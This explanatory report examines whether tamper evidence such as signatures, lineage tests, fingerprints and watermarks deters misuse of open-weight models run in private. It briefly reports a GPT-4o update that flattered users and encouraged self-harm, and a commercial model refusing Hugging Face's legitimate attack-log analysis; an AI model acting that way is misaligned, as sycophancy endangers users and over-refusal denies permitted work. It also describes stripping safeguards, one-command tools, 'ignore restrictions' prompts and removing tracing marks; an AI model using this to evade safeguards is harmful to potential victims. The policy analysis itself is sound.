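# Does tamper evidence deter misuse of open-weight AI models that are run in private?

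## What tamper evidence is and how it could deter

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone with the weights has the whole model. DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, stay on their developers' servers, and users reach them over the internet.

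A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Developers of open-weight models also cannot observe or trace how people use them, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

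Many developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some supply filters to run alongside them. Whoever runs an open-weight model can leave the filters off. The refusals are in the weights, but the user can edit those too, either by training the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by changing parameters directly. The result is a stripped model, which sellers and hobbyists also call "uncensored" or "abliterated". In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) stripped all 21 open-weight language models they tried, and each model kept most of its general ability. Five of them were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against this kind of tampering. The 21 models were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, but early runs on two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

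The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to do this. They may not need the skill, because other people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues.

### Resistance and evidence

A pill manufacturer can fit a jar with a lid that is very hard to open, or it can paste a paper strip over an ordinary lid. Anyone can tear the strip, but the tear stays visible. The hard-to-open lid provides tamper resistance, and the strip provides tamper evidence.

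US drug regulation did not distinguish tamper resistance from tamper evidence for sixteen years. In 1982, after seven people in the Chicago area died from Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to require "tamper-resistant" packaging, meaning packaging that would show a breach. The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) changed the term to "tamper-evident" because the old one implied that a package was difficult to breach. It also describes a 1991 case in which two people died from poisoned Sudafed capsules. The package had met the standard and the signs of tampering were "both numerous and conspicuous", but such signs protect only people who look for them.

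Tamper resistance in AI models means designing safeguards to be hard to remove, and so far it has worked poorly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, undoing current tamper-resistant training takes dozens of examples and a matter of minutes. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data worked more than ten times better in the institute's joint experiments, but making a model ignorant of biological weapons is different from making it refuse to discuss them. Tamper evidence is based on the assumption that someone will remove the safeguards. It covers any means by which someone can later recognise that a model has changed, or which model produced an output.

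The paper seal on a pill jar warns a buyer that a stranger may have opened it, and the buyer has good reason to check. The comparison doesn't hold for someone who removes a model's safeguards for their own use, because they are both the tamperer and the buyer. They already know about the tampering and don't mind it, so the evidence can affect them only if it reaches someone else.

### Four forms of evidence

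| Form of evidence | What the examiner needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the published file or its signature | The modified file | The file differs from the original |
| Lineage test | Usually the weights of both models | The two models share an ancestor |
| Fingerprint | The ability to query the model, or its weights | Which original model lies underneath |
| Output watermark | The text or image | A marked model produced it |

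File comparison is the method most similar to the paper strip. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing a single parameter changes the string. The developer signs the hashes with a private key and publishes them, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format in which one signature covers all of a model's files. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its catalogue this way since March 2025, and IBM gives users instructions for checking the signatures on its Granite models.

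A signature helps people confirm that they have the original model, but someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards can leave the signature off. A failed check also looks the same whether the change removed the model's refusals or taught it medical vocabulary, and it doesn't show which original the altered file came from.

Lineage tests supply that last piece. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, work from the weights alone. A modern language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the signal passing through. For each block they multiply the matrices by which the signal enters and leaves, subtract the part of the product that all trained models of this design have in common, and keep the remainder as the block's signature. The lineage score of models A and B is the average similarity of their paired blocks:

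S(A, B) = (1/n) · Σ ⟨φᵢ(A), φᵢ(B)⟩

Here φᵢ(A) is the signature of block i in model A, scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all n blocks. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. The test returns "related" only when the score is higher than that of every independently trained model in a comparison set. If the set contains m truly independent models, an unrelated model passes with probability at most 1/(m + 1), so an accuser needs 99 of them to reduce that risk to one per cent. On public models with the same dimensions as Meta's LLaMA-2, the test correctly classified three descendants and seven unrelated models.

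The score is symmetric, so it cannot show which model is the parent. It also misses distillation, where someone trains a new model to imitate another's answers, because the new model inherits no weights.

These tests work at scale on uploaded files. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts nearly three million repositories, and more than 60 per cent of its models are listed without a parent model. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) built a tool that samples a few hundred megabytes of an uploaded model instead of downloading all of it, which would take about 15 gigabytes. It found the right parent for all 13 derived models in their benchmark and raised no false alarm on 107 unrelated pairings. They treat a false accusation as the tool's worst possible error, so it reports only that the weights are statistically consistent with derivation from a given model.

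A few lineage tests work without access to the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares how often two models give matching answers to the same prompts, with unrelated models as the baseline. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on models memorizing recent training material better than older material. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to the original's training examples the later they appeared in the original's training, it almost certainly descends from the original. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was about one in a hundred million or lower for all but six. This test requires the examiner to know the order of the original's training data.

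A fingerprint is a hidden behaviour or parameter pattern that identifies a model. Some developers plant one. The method in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) makes a model reveal its owner's signature through its answers to ordinary-looking questions, and it recovered the signature from all three open-weight models tested. Other fingerprints are unintended, such as a characteristic response to an odd prompt. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "fingerprint" only for the unintended kind and calls planted ones watermarks. Like many papers, this report calls both kinds fingerprints, and it uses "watermark" only for signals in a model's outputs.

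A fingerprint identifies the original model but doesn't show whether anyone has modified it. Someone who finds Llama's fingerprint behind a chat service learns only that the service runs on Llama, as many do. To find out whether the operator removed the model's safeguards, they have to ask it for things the original refuses. Even then, getting an answer doesn't prove the safeguards are gone, because a cleverly worded instruction (a jailbreak) can get forbidden answers out of an intact model.

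Output watermarks travel with the text itself. In the standard scheme, a secret key picks out a set of favoured words at each step, and the software that generates the text nudges the model towards them. A detector with the key then finds more favoured words than chance would produce. The person running an open-weight model controls that software and can switch the nudging off. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, therefore build the nudge into the model's final layer of weights. The developer releases only this marked version, keeps the original private, and scores a suspect text of T tokens (words or pieces of words) like this:

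LLR = (1/T) · Σ log [ p_marked(token) / p_original(token) ]

Each probability is the one the model assigns to a token given the text before it, so the score measures how much better the marked model predicts the passage than the unmarked one. The examiner does not need the prompt. In experiments by Bakshi and colleagues, the method caught about 99 per cent of marked passages and flagged 1 per cent of unmarked ones. At that rate, a platform screening a million human posts would wrongly flag ten thousand of them. The researchers also warn that typical scores shift with the source of the text, so no single error rate applies to all text. The method is useless for any model whose original weights are already public.

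Developers have to plant fingerprints and watermarks before they release a model. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025 and found no mention of any technique for tracing the model after release, though a developer may use one without saying so. Users may also be able to remove the marks.

### Deterrence by punishment

Strategists distinguish two ways to discourage an act. Deterrence by denial makes the act fail, as a lid that will not open does. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible and attaches an expected cost to being caught. Tamper resistance belongs to the first kind and tamper evidence to the second. For a person who is thinking of misusing a stripped model, the cost is real only if five things happen:

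1. Someone else sees the model or something it produced.
2. That observer recognises it as coming from a modified model.
3. Someone identifies the person or organisation responsible.
4. What that person or organisation did broke a rule, whether a law, a licence or a platform's terms.
5. Someone with the power to do so imposes a cost.

If any condition fails, no penalty follows, so a penalty can be no more likely than the least likely condition. To be deterred, a would-be misuser must also expect all the conditions to be met. A secret mark may help an investigator, but it won't deter people who don't know it exists.

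All four forms of evidence address condition 2, but most meet only half of it. They provide model attribution, which identifies the model, but don't show whether anyone had modified it. Condition 3 requires personal attribution, which identifies the person responsible, and even a perfect watermark on an anonymous post does not provide that. The UK AI Security Institute compares model tracing to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though criminals can get round it with some effort. The comparison is fair, but police dust for prints after a crime has come to light, and they match them against people whose prints they have. Conditions 1 and 3 must therefore be met by other means.

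Condition 2 can be hard to meet even when the others look easy. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had the weights, and everyone knew whose model it was. One statistical pattern in the two models correlated at 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from its host site, and, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was in a position to rerun the numbers. The dispute was about copying, not safeguards, but an accusation that someone had stripped a model's safeguards would face the same problem.

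### Three cases of private use

Private use means running a model on hardware the user controls, where no outsider can inspect the weights or see the user's queries. It excludes uploading a modified model for others to download, because that makes the file public and all four forms of evidence can then apply. There are three cases of private use, which differ in what reaches the outside world.

Sometimes a user asks a stripped model how to do something harmful, reads the answer and closes the window, and nothing leaves the machine. None of the four forms can work in this case, because nobody else has a file, query or text to examine, and the chain breaks at condition 1. If the user later acts on the advice, the act may be visible, but it will carry no watermark. Police who seize the computer for some other reason could compare its files with the published originals, but they would already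 have a suspect.

In the second case, the user keeps the model hidden but releases its outputs, such as fake reviews, propaganda, fraudulent emails or sexual images of real people. An output watermark could work here if the developer built it into the weights before release, but labels that a hosted service adds on its own servers would be missing because the user doesn't go through one. The text-only version of Kuditipudi and colleagues' lineage test might also work. They imagine a developer who suspects that a social media bot runs on its model and has only the account's posts as evidence. A few hundred tokens can be enough, provided the developer retrains the last stretch of its model several times on reshuffled data for comparison. Either method can identify the model, but not the account holder, who stays anonymous unless the platform or the police can find out who it is.

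The third case is a model on the operator's own hardware behind a website, app or chatbot that other people can query. An outside examiner can't access the weights, so file comparison and weight-based lineage tests won't work. Fingerprints suit this case best because their designers had it in mind, and query-based lineage tests also fit. A watermark detector can check the service's answers. An examiner can also send forbidden requests, which gives some indication of whether the underlying model has lost its refusals. These methods expose the service and perhaps its operator, but only the operator can see the customers' own queries.

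## Three views on whether it deters

Outsiders have little or nothing to examine when a model is run in private, and there are three views on what this means for deterrence. The first is that tamper evidence can still deter, because most users get their stripped models from suppliers who cannot hide. The second is that private use defeats deterrence. The third is that tamper evidence is worth having for reasons other than deterrence, and that developers should address private misuse by building models that lack the dangerous knowledge.

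Nobody seems to have published a complete argument for any of these views. The numbered arguments below are reconstructions, each made as strong as possible, and the surrounding text names the people who hold the separate parts.

### Four tiers of users

The first two views both depend on who is able to strip a model. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, divide potential misusers into four tiers in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*:

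- **Ordinary users** do not change a model's weights. They run models with ready-made software and use published jailbreaks and other off-the-shelf tools to get round the safeguards.
- **Skilled developers** have a single powerful machine and use public tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
- **Professional teams** have the engineers to fine-tune a model fully, edit it and build larger systems around it.
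- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to those of the team that developed the model.

Concordia AI and Z.AI think the interaction between the tiers matters more than any one of them. Ordinary users don't have to remove safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and release the result for everyone to download. An open release reaches all four tiers at once, so the two organisations suggest that a model may need to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability if its weights will be public.

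If ordinary users depend on other people to strip models for them, that can also be a reason for hope, because anyone who can put pressure on those people can affect what ordinary users do.

### Suppliers have something to lose

The argument that tamper evidence deters where it matters goes like this:

1. Most people who use stripped models did not strip them. They downloaded one or paid for access to one.
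2. A supplier cannot reach many people without publishing a file or running a service, and outsiders can examine both.
3. A few suppliers account for much of the supply.
4. Many of these suppliers have names, customers and contracts, and would lose some of their business if someone could prove what they had done to which model.
5. Suppliers who expect such a loss will hold back, or will leave the safeguards in place.
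6. When suppliers hold back, the users who depend on them go without.

*Conclusion:* Tamper evidence reduces misuse on private machines, even though nobody looks inside those machines.

This argument doesn't require the private user to fear anything. The threat of punishment falls on the supplier, and the user who looks for a stripped model finds none, or only a poor one. Private use is therefore a much weaker objection than it first appears. Premise 3 also has some support. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed and repackaged copies of stripped models on Hugging Face.

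Those who design ways of identifying models come closest to this view. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two kinds of dishonest supplier. One fine-tunes an open image model, sells access to it in breach of the licence and claims that it is a different model. The other fine-tunes an open model on illegal material and offers it to the public as the unmodified original, so that the original developer is blamed for its output. *Mark Your LLM* similarly targets violations of intellectual property and of the rules on use. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) presents fingerprints as a foundation for auditing AI services and holding them to account. Concordia AI and Z.AI write that techniques for tracing models "raise the cost of anonymous misuse", although people can defeat them with some effort.

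All of this is about how to catch a supplier. Premises 5 and 6, which go from catching suppliers to changing their behaviour, are part of the reconstruction.

Some designers mark only the harmful outputs. *Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model before its release to add a hidden tag when someone asks it for a phishing email, a fraudulent message that tricks the reader into clicking a link or giving up a password, but not when someone asks for an ordinary email. In the simplest version, the tag is a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen, placed after "Dear" or "Subject". A mail provider can search for this character almost instantly, whereas the AI-based phishing detector used for comparison took between five and seven minutes on the same test.

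Paladin is aimed at criminal vendors, who strip open-weight models and sell them to fraudsters. Pang and colleagues say their goal is detection, not attribution, so Paladin fits the supplier argument less well than its target suggests. A mail provider that finds the tag can block the message without knowing who sent it or which vendor sold the model. If the provider blocks it, the fraud fails, which is deterrence by denial. The vendor might still lose customers, because fraudsters won't keep paying for emails that never arrive, but that punishment doesn't depend on exposing the vendor.

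The tag also depends on secrecy. Pang and colleagues concede that vendors who learn about it can easily remove it by further fine-tuning. But a secret tag deters nobody, so a developer who wants to deter vendors has to reveal information that helps them remove it. The developer could announce that some of its models carry tags without saying which models or what kind, but a careful vendor would then retrain every model.

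The supplier argument has three weak points. First, it works only against suppliers with something to hide. Evidence can expose the two dishonest suppliers above because they lie about what they offer, but many suppliers of stripped models don't lie. According to 10a Labs, the commercial service Venice.ai sells access to models with "uncensored" in their names at published prices. A fingerprint would reveal nothing about such a product that the seller hasn't already disclosed. The seller would face pressure only if a rule banned selling stripped models or a business partner objected to the sales.

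The second weak point is that a single release can serve everyone, so misuse doesn't fall in proportion to the number of people deterred. Suppose that 100 people can strip a model and are willing to publish it, and that the threat of exposure deters each of them independently with 99 per cent probability. The chance that all of them are deterred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 such people, it is about 0.004 per cent. Once a stripped model is released, other people copy it, so punishing the person who made it does not remove it from circulation.

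A defender of the argument can reply that stripped models only have to become harder to find and use, because ordinary users give up easily. 10a Labs offers some support for this, finding that the number of applications built on stripped models followed how easy the models were to install much more closely than how many of them existed. On this view, the suppliers who matter are the few who package raw uploads to run on a laptop with one command. They are easier to identify than the people who strip the models, and there are fewer large ones.

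The third weak point is that premise 1 may not stay true. Heretic, a tool released in late 2025, strips a model's safeguards with a single command. As such tools get easier to use, ordinary users need a supplier less, and people who strip their own models at home have no reputation at stake.

### Nobody examines a private machine

The opposite argument starts from the people who don't need suppliers:

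1. People hold back from misuse when they expect to pay for it, and they expect this only if they think someone could find out.
2. On a private machine nobody else sees the weights or the queries, and nothing reports back to the developer.
3. Outputs that leave the machine may reveal the model, but they do not reveal the user.
4. The people who could do the most harm are also the best able to strip a model themselves, run it on their own hardware and clean whatever they release.
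5. These people account for most of the harm that society has reason to fear.

*Conclusion:* Tamper evidence does not deter the misuse that matters most.

People who write about open-weight models agree on premise 2. The Counterfactual's newsletter essay *The Open-Weight Problem* gives the example of someone who uses an open-weight model to plan a biological attack, and states that "there is typically no way to know". Concordia AI and Z.AI add that developers cannot trace specific instances of misuse to a source, which makes harmful uses harder to prevent and to remedy. Neither source uses this to argue that tamper evidence fails as a deterrent, so the conclusion is again a reconstruction.

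Concordia AI and Z.AI thus give both sides an argument. They say that developers cannot attribute misuse, but also that tracing techniques make anonymous misuse harder. These claims are compatible. A developer who has planted no mark and receives no reports has no evidence for tracing misuse, but one who has planted a mark might recognise the model behind an output if the output comes to light with the mark intact. How much this hinders misuse depends on how often that happens.

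Premise 3 holds to some extent even for services that keep records. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) considers a service that logs every request and puts a user-specific mark in every image. Neither the log nor the mark identifies a person with certainty, because people share accounts, thieves take them over, and the person who publishes an image may not have generated it. Someone who runs a stripped model at home has no account or log, so an investigator starts with much less.

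Premise 4 draws on the upper tiers of the Concordia AI and Z.AI classification. Professional teams and well-resourced actors can do the stripping themselves and study the published research on marks and how to remove them. Concordia AI and Z.AI expect misuse of the very largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of expertise and computing power. If the most powerful models are the most dangerous, the people able to misuse the most dangerous models are the least likely to rely on a visible supplier.

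This last point can also support the opposite conclusion, because large models need large machines. A group that doesn't own enough hardware has to rent it, and the rental company has a record of the customer's payments even if it never looks at what the customer runs. The Counterfactual's essay mentions cloud-hosted models as a possible exception to the lack of monitoring. A rented server is not fully private in the sense used here, so the most powerful models may be harder to run unseen than small ones that fit on a laptop.

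Premise 1 is about what people expect, and people can be wrong. Someone who believes that every AI-generated text carries a hidden signature may hold back even if no such signature exists. Evidence that nobody examines can therefore deter for a while, if potential misusers don't know this. The effect would probably be weakest among skilled people, who can check the code. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a real risk because they assume that a private machine hides everything.

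The supplier argument and the private-use argument contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because premise 1 of the supplier argument is about the number of users and premise 5 of the private-use argument is about the amount of harm. Suppose that 99 per cent of misusers depend on suppliers and 1 per cent strip their own models. If everyone does about the same amount of damage, as with small frauds, whatever deters the suppliers would prevent nearly all the harm. If one person in the remaining 1 per cent can start an epidemic, it hardly matters how the other 99 per cent behave. So tamper evidence could deter some kinds of misuse well and others badly, and a single answer for misuse in general would hide that difference.

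### Evidence for tracing, denial for private misuse

On the third view, both arguments ask tamper evidence to do the wrong job:

1. Tamper evidence is useful to someone who has a model or an output to examine and wants to know where it came from.
2. Researchers, customers, licence holders and investigators are often in that position. Nobody is in that position when the misuse stays on a private machine.
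3. Only a safeguard that works with nobody watching can limit misuse in private.
4. Filters and trained refusals are not safeguards of this kind, because the user can remove them.
5. Missing knowledge is, because stripping a model's refusals cannot uncover something that the model never learned.

*Conclusion:* Developers should use tamper evidence for tracing and checking, and should rely on denial to limit private misuse.

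Most of the third view is in Casper and colleagues and in the guidance from the UK AI Security Institute. Both recommend techniques for tracing models and justify these by what people can learn from tracing. The institute's researchers rate filtering training data and auditing a model before release, with full access to its weights, as the two most important techniques for open-weight models, though they describe these ratings as best guesses. Neither group claims that tracing cannot deter misuse, so that part of the third view is an inference from their priorities.

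Tracing has several uses even if it deters no one. Casper and colleagues want researchers to be able to identify a model and any modifications made since its release. This would let them study how stripped models spread, which is difficult because people share open-weight models on everything from Hugging Face to dark-web forums, as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle to tracing is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt the techniques, more than the techniques themselves.

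Recipients can also check what they have been given. *DistDNA* (2026) presents a fingerprint based on a model's answers to ordinary questions. A company could use it to notice that its service had accidentally switched to a different model. Casper and colleagues describe a more ambitious method called proof of training, a cryptographic record that a model went through a particular training process. A developer could use it to prove, for instance, that it had left out a certain kind of harmful data. Producing such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computing power.

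Tracing can help enforce licences and help investigators after harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues note that knowing which model was involved can inform the response. If a stripped version of a particular model turns up in a fraud case, a hosting site can look for other copies and the developer can warn other people. The technology doesn't have to work as well for this as it does for deterring suppliers. *DistDNA* warns that similar answers do not by themselves prove copied weights or a broken licence, and that a false accusation can cause reputational and legal harm. It recommends supporting documents or a comparison of the weights, and a way for the accused to contest the result. An investigator can treat an uncertain match as a lead, but punishing a supplier requires proof.

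Tracing puts privacy at risk whichever view is right. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research and ordinary users. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends that tracing reveal no more than a particular claim requires, so that ordinary creative work does not become permanently traceable. Limiting tracing in this way is harder when the aim is deterrence, because threatening every misuser with tracing requires marks that cover all users.

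### The case for denial

Denial depends only on whether the model can do the harmful thing. It requires none of the five conditions that punishment depends on, such as an observer, a rule or a suspect, so it suits private use.

Filtering means finding dangerous material, such as papers on making pathogens more transmissible, and removing it before the model trains on it. Casper and colleagues explain that models acquire most of their core knowledge during the first stage of training, and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Training a model to refuse requests leaves that knowledge in place, so a user who removes the refusals can still access it. With a filtered model, the user has to supply the missing knowledge. In the UK AI Security Institute's joint experiments with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to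 train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering does not make a model permanently safe. Casper and colleagues report that some filtered models resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but that this much fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker's main difficulty may be collecting the dangerous text to train on, though they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. Someone who already has the text may not need to train the model at all, because filtering removes the model's own knowledge but not its ability to use text it is given. In one experiment, a model with no knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when the researchers gave it a document that contained the answer.

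Filtering results also vary between attempts. Casper and colleagues report that one filter had no effect when OpenAI's researchers applied it to gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work when a developer removes the data on an entire field of science or engineering. It works less well on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. Hacking is hard to filter because the knowledge needed to attack a computer system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend one.

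Denial is therefore strongest against misuse that depends on rare technical knowledge, such as making biological weapons. It is weak against fraud, because any model that can write a polite customer email can also write one that impersonates a bank. The same is true of much propaganda and harassment. The outputs of these kinds of misuse have to reach other people, so a detector can examine them. If tamper evidence deters anyone, it is more likely to deter these users than someone who privately asks a model how to grow a pathogen.

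The most complete form of denial is to keep the weights private, which the UK AI Security Institute calls a strong defence against many of the risks. A developer can also delay their release. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in 2026, it first let vetted security partners test the model, then gave wider access through its own service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Delay gives defenders time to prepare, but the denial ends when the weights are published. Developers release weights mainly so that researchers can study the model and companies can run it on their own machines, and keeping the weights private for good would prevent both.

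### Five questions that divide the views

1. **How much use of stripped models comes into view?** The supplier argument needs most use to pass through public files and services. The private-use argument needs the most harmful use to stay out of sight.
2. **Does the evidence survive someone who tries to remove it?** Researchers who track the spread of models can tolerate marks that a determined person can remove, because most of the models they study belong to people who never tried. Deterrence has to work on the people who do try.
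3. **Does stripping a model break a rule?** If it doesn't, exposure costs a supplier only its reputation, and a supplier that advertises uncensored models has built its reputation on them.
4. **Who has something to lose?** Companies and known sellers have customers, contracts and bank accounts. Anonymous users may have nothing that anyone can reach, and a state may be able to shrug off the accusation.
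5. **Can a small chance of detection deter?** The private-use argument treats a small chance as if it were none. That is a mistake if a severe penalty can make up for poor odds, or if people overestimate how easily others can trace them.

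## How much use of stripped models comes into view

Nobody can count the people who run stripped models in private. Researchers have instead counted files on public websites, servers that people left open to the internet, and AI services that criminals sell to each other. The supply of stripped models is easy to see, but their use is mostly hidden, and how much of it researchers can see depends a lot on who was careless or talked about it.

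### Files on public websites

Most of the counts come from Hugging Face, where anyone can search models by name and description. *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), from the security company ThreatDown, covers five labels that publishers give their own models: "abliterated", "uncensored", "heretic", "decensored" and "unfiltered". Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives a figure for abliterated models alone, and cites the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, a US research consortium, for the finding that they now outnumber models stripped in other ways. 10a Labs used 55 search terms, went through the accounts of known publishers and had an AI model sort the results. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) went beyond labels with a program that could infer that a model would not refuse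 if its description named an uncensored parent or a training dataset full of harmful material.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without working safeguards, including copies | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Stripped originals, and repackaged copies of them | 3,471 and 8,164 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Abliterated models | More than 6,000 (about 600 in 2024) |
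| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Models with any of five labels | 6,644 |

The totals differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. About three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found are copies compressed to fit on ordinary hardware. Their total also includes models that never had safeguards to strip, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer released with no moderation. It is the most downloaded model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads. The top ten models account for nearly half of the list's downloads, and seven of them are the original developers' own releases.

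The number of stripped models is growing fast, though not steadily. ThreatDown found 75 new ones from July 2025, 822 from April 2026, 561 from May and 611 from June. The rise began in November 2025, probably because of Heretic, a tool that strips a model with one command. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new originals. One account used the tool on 72 families of models in 79 days, so a single person can add dozens of models without any increase in the number of users.

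All four counts rely on what publishers disclose, and none used a fingerprint or lineage test. That would be a problem for anyone using the counts to judge whether deterrence worked. If exposure began to harm publishers, they could drop the word "uncensored" from their models' titles, and the counts would fall even if people went on using the models as before. Testing the models directly would avoid this problem, but refusal is a matter of degree. When Lin and colleagues put harmful questions to a sample of the models their program had flagged, the models answered 69 per cent of them, compared with 23 per cent for ordinary models.

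### Downloads, users and misuse

The 6,644 models in ThreatDown's count had 22 million downloads in 30 days, an average of about 3,300 each. Hugging Face counts requests for files, so one user can account for many downloads. A rented server may fetch the same model every time it starts, and a hobbyist may fetch four sizes of one model to see which runs best on a laptop.

Download counts can also understate use. Someone can download a model once and let thousands of people use it through a chatbot. 10a Labs found 110 applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that connect uncensored models to the messaging service Telegram. Hugging Face also doesn't count copies downloaded from other sites. Of the 1,643 GitHub applications that 10a Labs linked to uncensored models, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama, a free program for running models that has its own library, and only 14 per cent mentioned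 direct downloads from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses Hugging Face downloads as its main measure of how widely people have adopted open models. That is reasonable for comparing one family of models with another, as long as the distortions affect both about equally, but it doesn't give the number of users.

A download isn't necessarily misuse either, since security researchers have reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* describes how Hugging Face's security team asked a commercial model to analyse the logs of an attack on the site, was blocked by the model's safeguards, and switched to an open-weight model on its own servers.

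Two studies tried to estimate what share of GitHub applications built on uncensored models serve a harmful purpose. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 applications. They judged 14, or 6 per cent, to be malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs classified 25 per cent of its 1,643 applications as harmful and the other 75 per cent as ambiguous, using an AI model whose judgements no human checked. The two groups searched at different times and used different thresholds for harm, so the true share could be near either figure. Both samples include only published applications, so they would miss a script that a fraudster kept private.

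Actual requests would be better evidence of use than files. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) comes closest to providing it. The investigators studied the most popular image tools on Hugging Face and set up their own there. Of the requests they monitored, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those, or about three in five of all requests monitored, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The investigators also found that 6.7 per cent targeted a minor.

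These figures show what some people ask for when a tool is free and nothing stops them. But they come from hosted tools, whose operators can see the requests. People who run image models at home may ask for the same things or worse, or most may be hobbyists making fantasy landscapes. The monitored requests don't show which, because they come from people who chose not to run the model themselves.

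### Servers left open

Some home machines become visible to outsiders by accident. Ollama answers requests only from the computer it runs on, unless the user changes one setting. If the user opens it to the internet without adding protection, strangers can find the machine and use its models.

For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS searched for such machines with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days they found 175,108 reachable hosts in 130 countries. They saw 36 per cent of these hosts only once, while 13 per cent accounted for about three quarters of all sightings. Home internet connections can change address, so the total may count some machines more than once.

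A count of hosts found by scanning may also include decoys. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts in a one-day scan and excluded about half because each ran so many services that it looked like a trap for attackers. Of the 10,600 that remained, 1,500 answered at least one of two harmless test questions.

These hosts belong to careless operators and to some who opened their servers on purpose. The sample leaves out everyone who kept the default setting, and someone who uses a stripped model for crime has more reason than most to keep it. Searching for more programs doesn't solve this. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) covers 320,102 public services running 15 different programs, but a scan can't find a machine that accepts no outside connections.

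At least 201 of the 175,108 hosts, about one in 870, used a standard "uncensored" prompt, which is text that the software sends to the model before the user's message, telling it to ignore its restrictions. SentinelLABS calls the figure a lower bound because the scan could only detect prompts that servers disclosed. The figure doesn't count stripped models, since people can also give these prompts to intact models, which may refuse anyway, and stripped models don't need them. The number of stripped models on these hosts could be many times higher than 201.

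Researchers may be able to get a better count from model names. An open Ollama server will list the models it holds, and many stripped models have "abliterated" or "dolphin" in their names (Dolphin is a popular uncensored family). Without sending any harmful requests, researchers could count the servers that list such names, though this would still cover only open servers.

The scan also shows that it can be hard to identify the person behind a host, even when the host is publicly visible. The researchers tried to classify each host by the kind of network it was on, but got no result for 16 per cent of hosts under one scheme and 19 per cent under another. SentinelLABS's conclusion that nearly a fifth of the infrastructure is anonymous is a little too strong, since an internet provider may know who pays for a connection that outsiders can't classify. The missing classifications also have nothing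 to do with which model a host runs.

Open servers create a worse problem for investigators, because strangers can use them for free at the owner's expense. If someone used a dentist's machine to generate a thousand scam messages, a fingerprint might correctly identify the model on that machine, but investigators could trace the messages only as far as the dentist.

### Services that criminals sell

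The figure of 212 malicious services comes from *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), which used samples collected in 2023. It combines 14 services sold in underground markets with 198 projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people can build a chatbot on top of an existing model.

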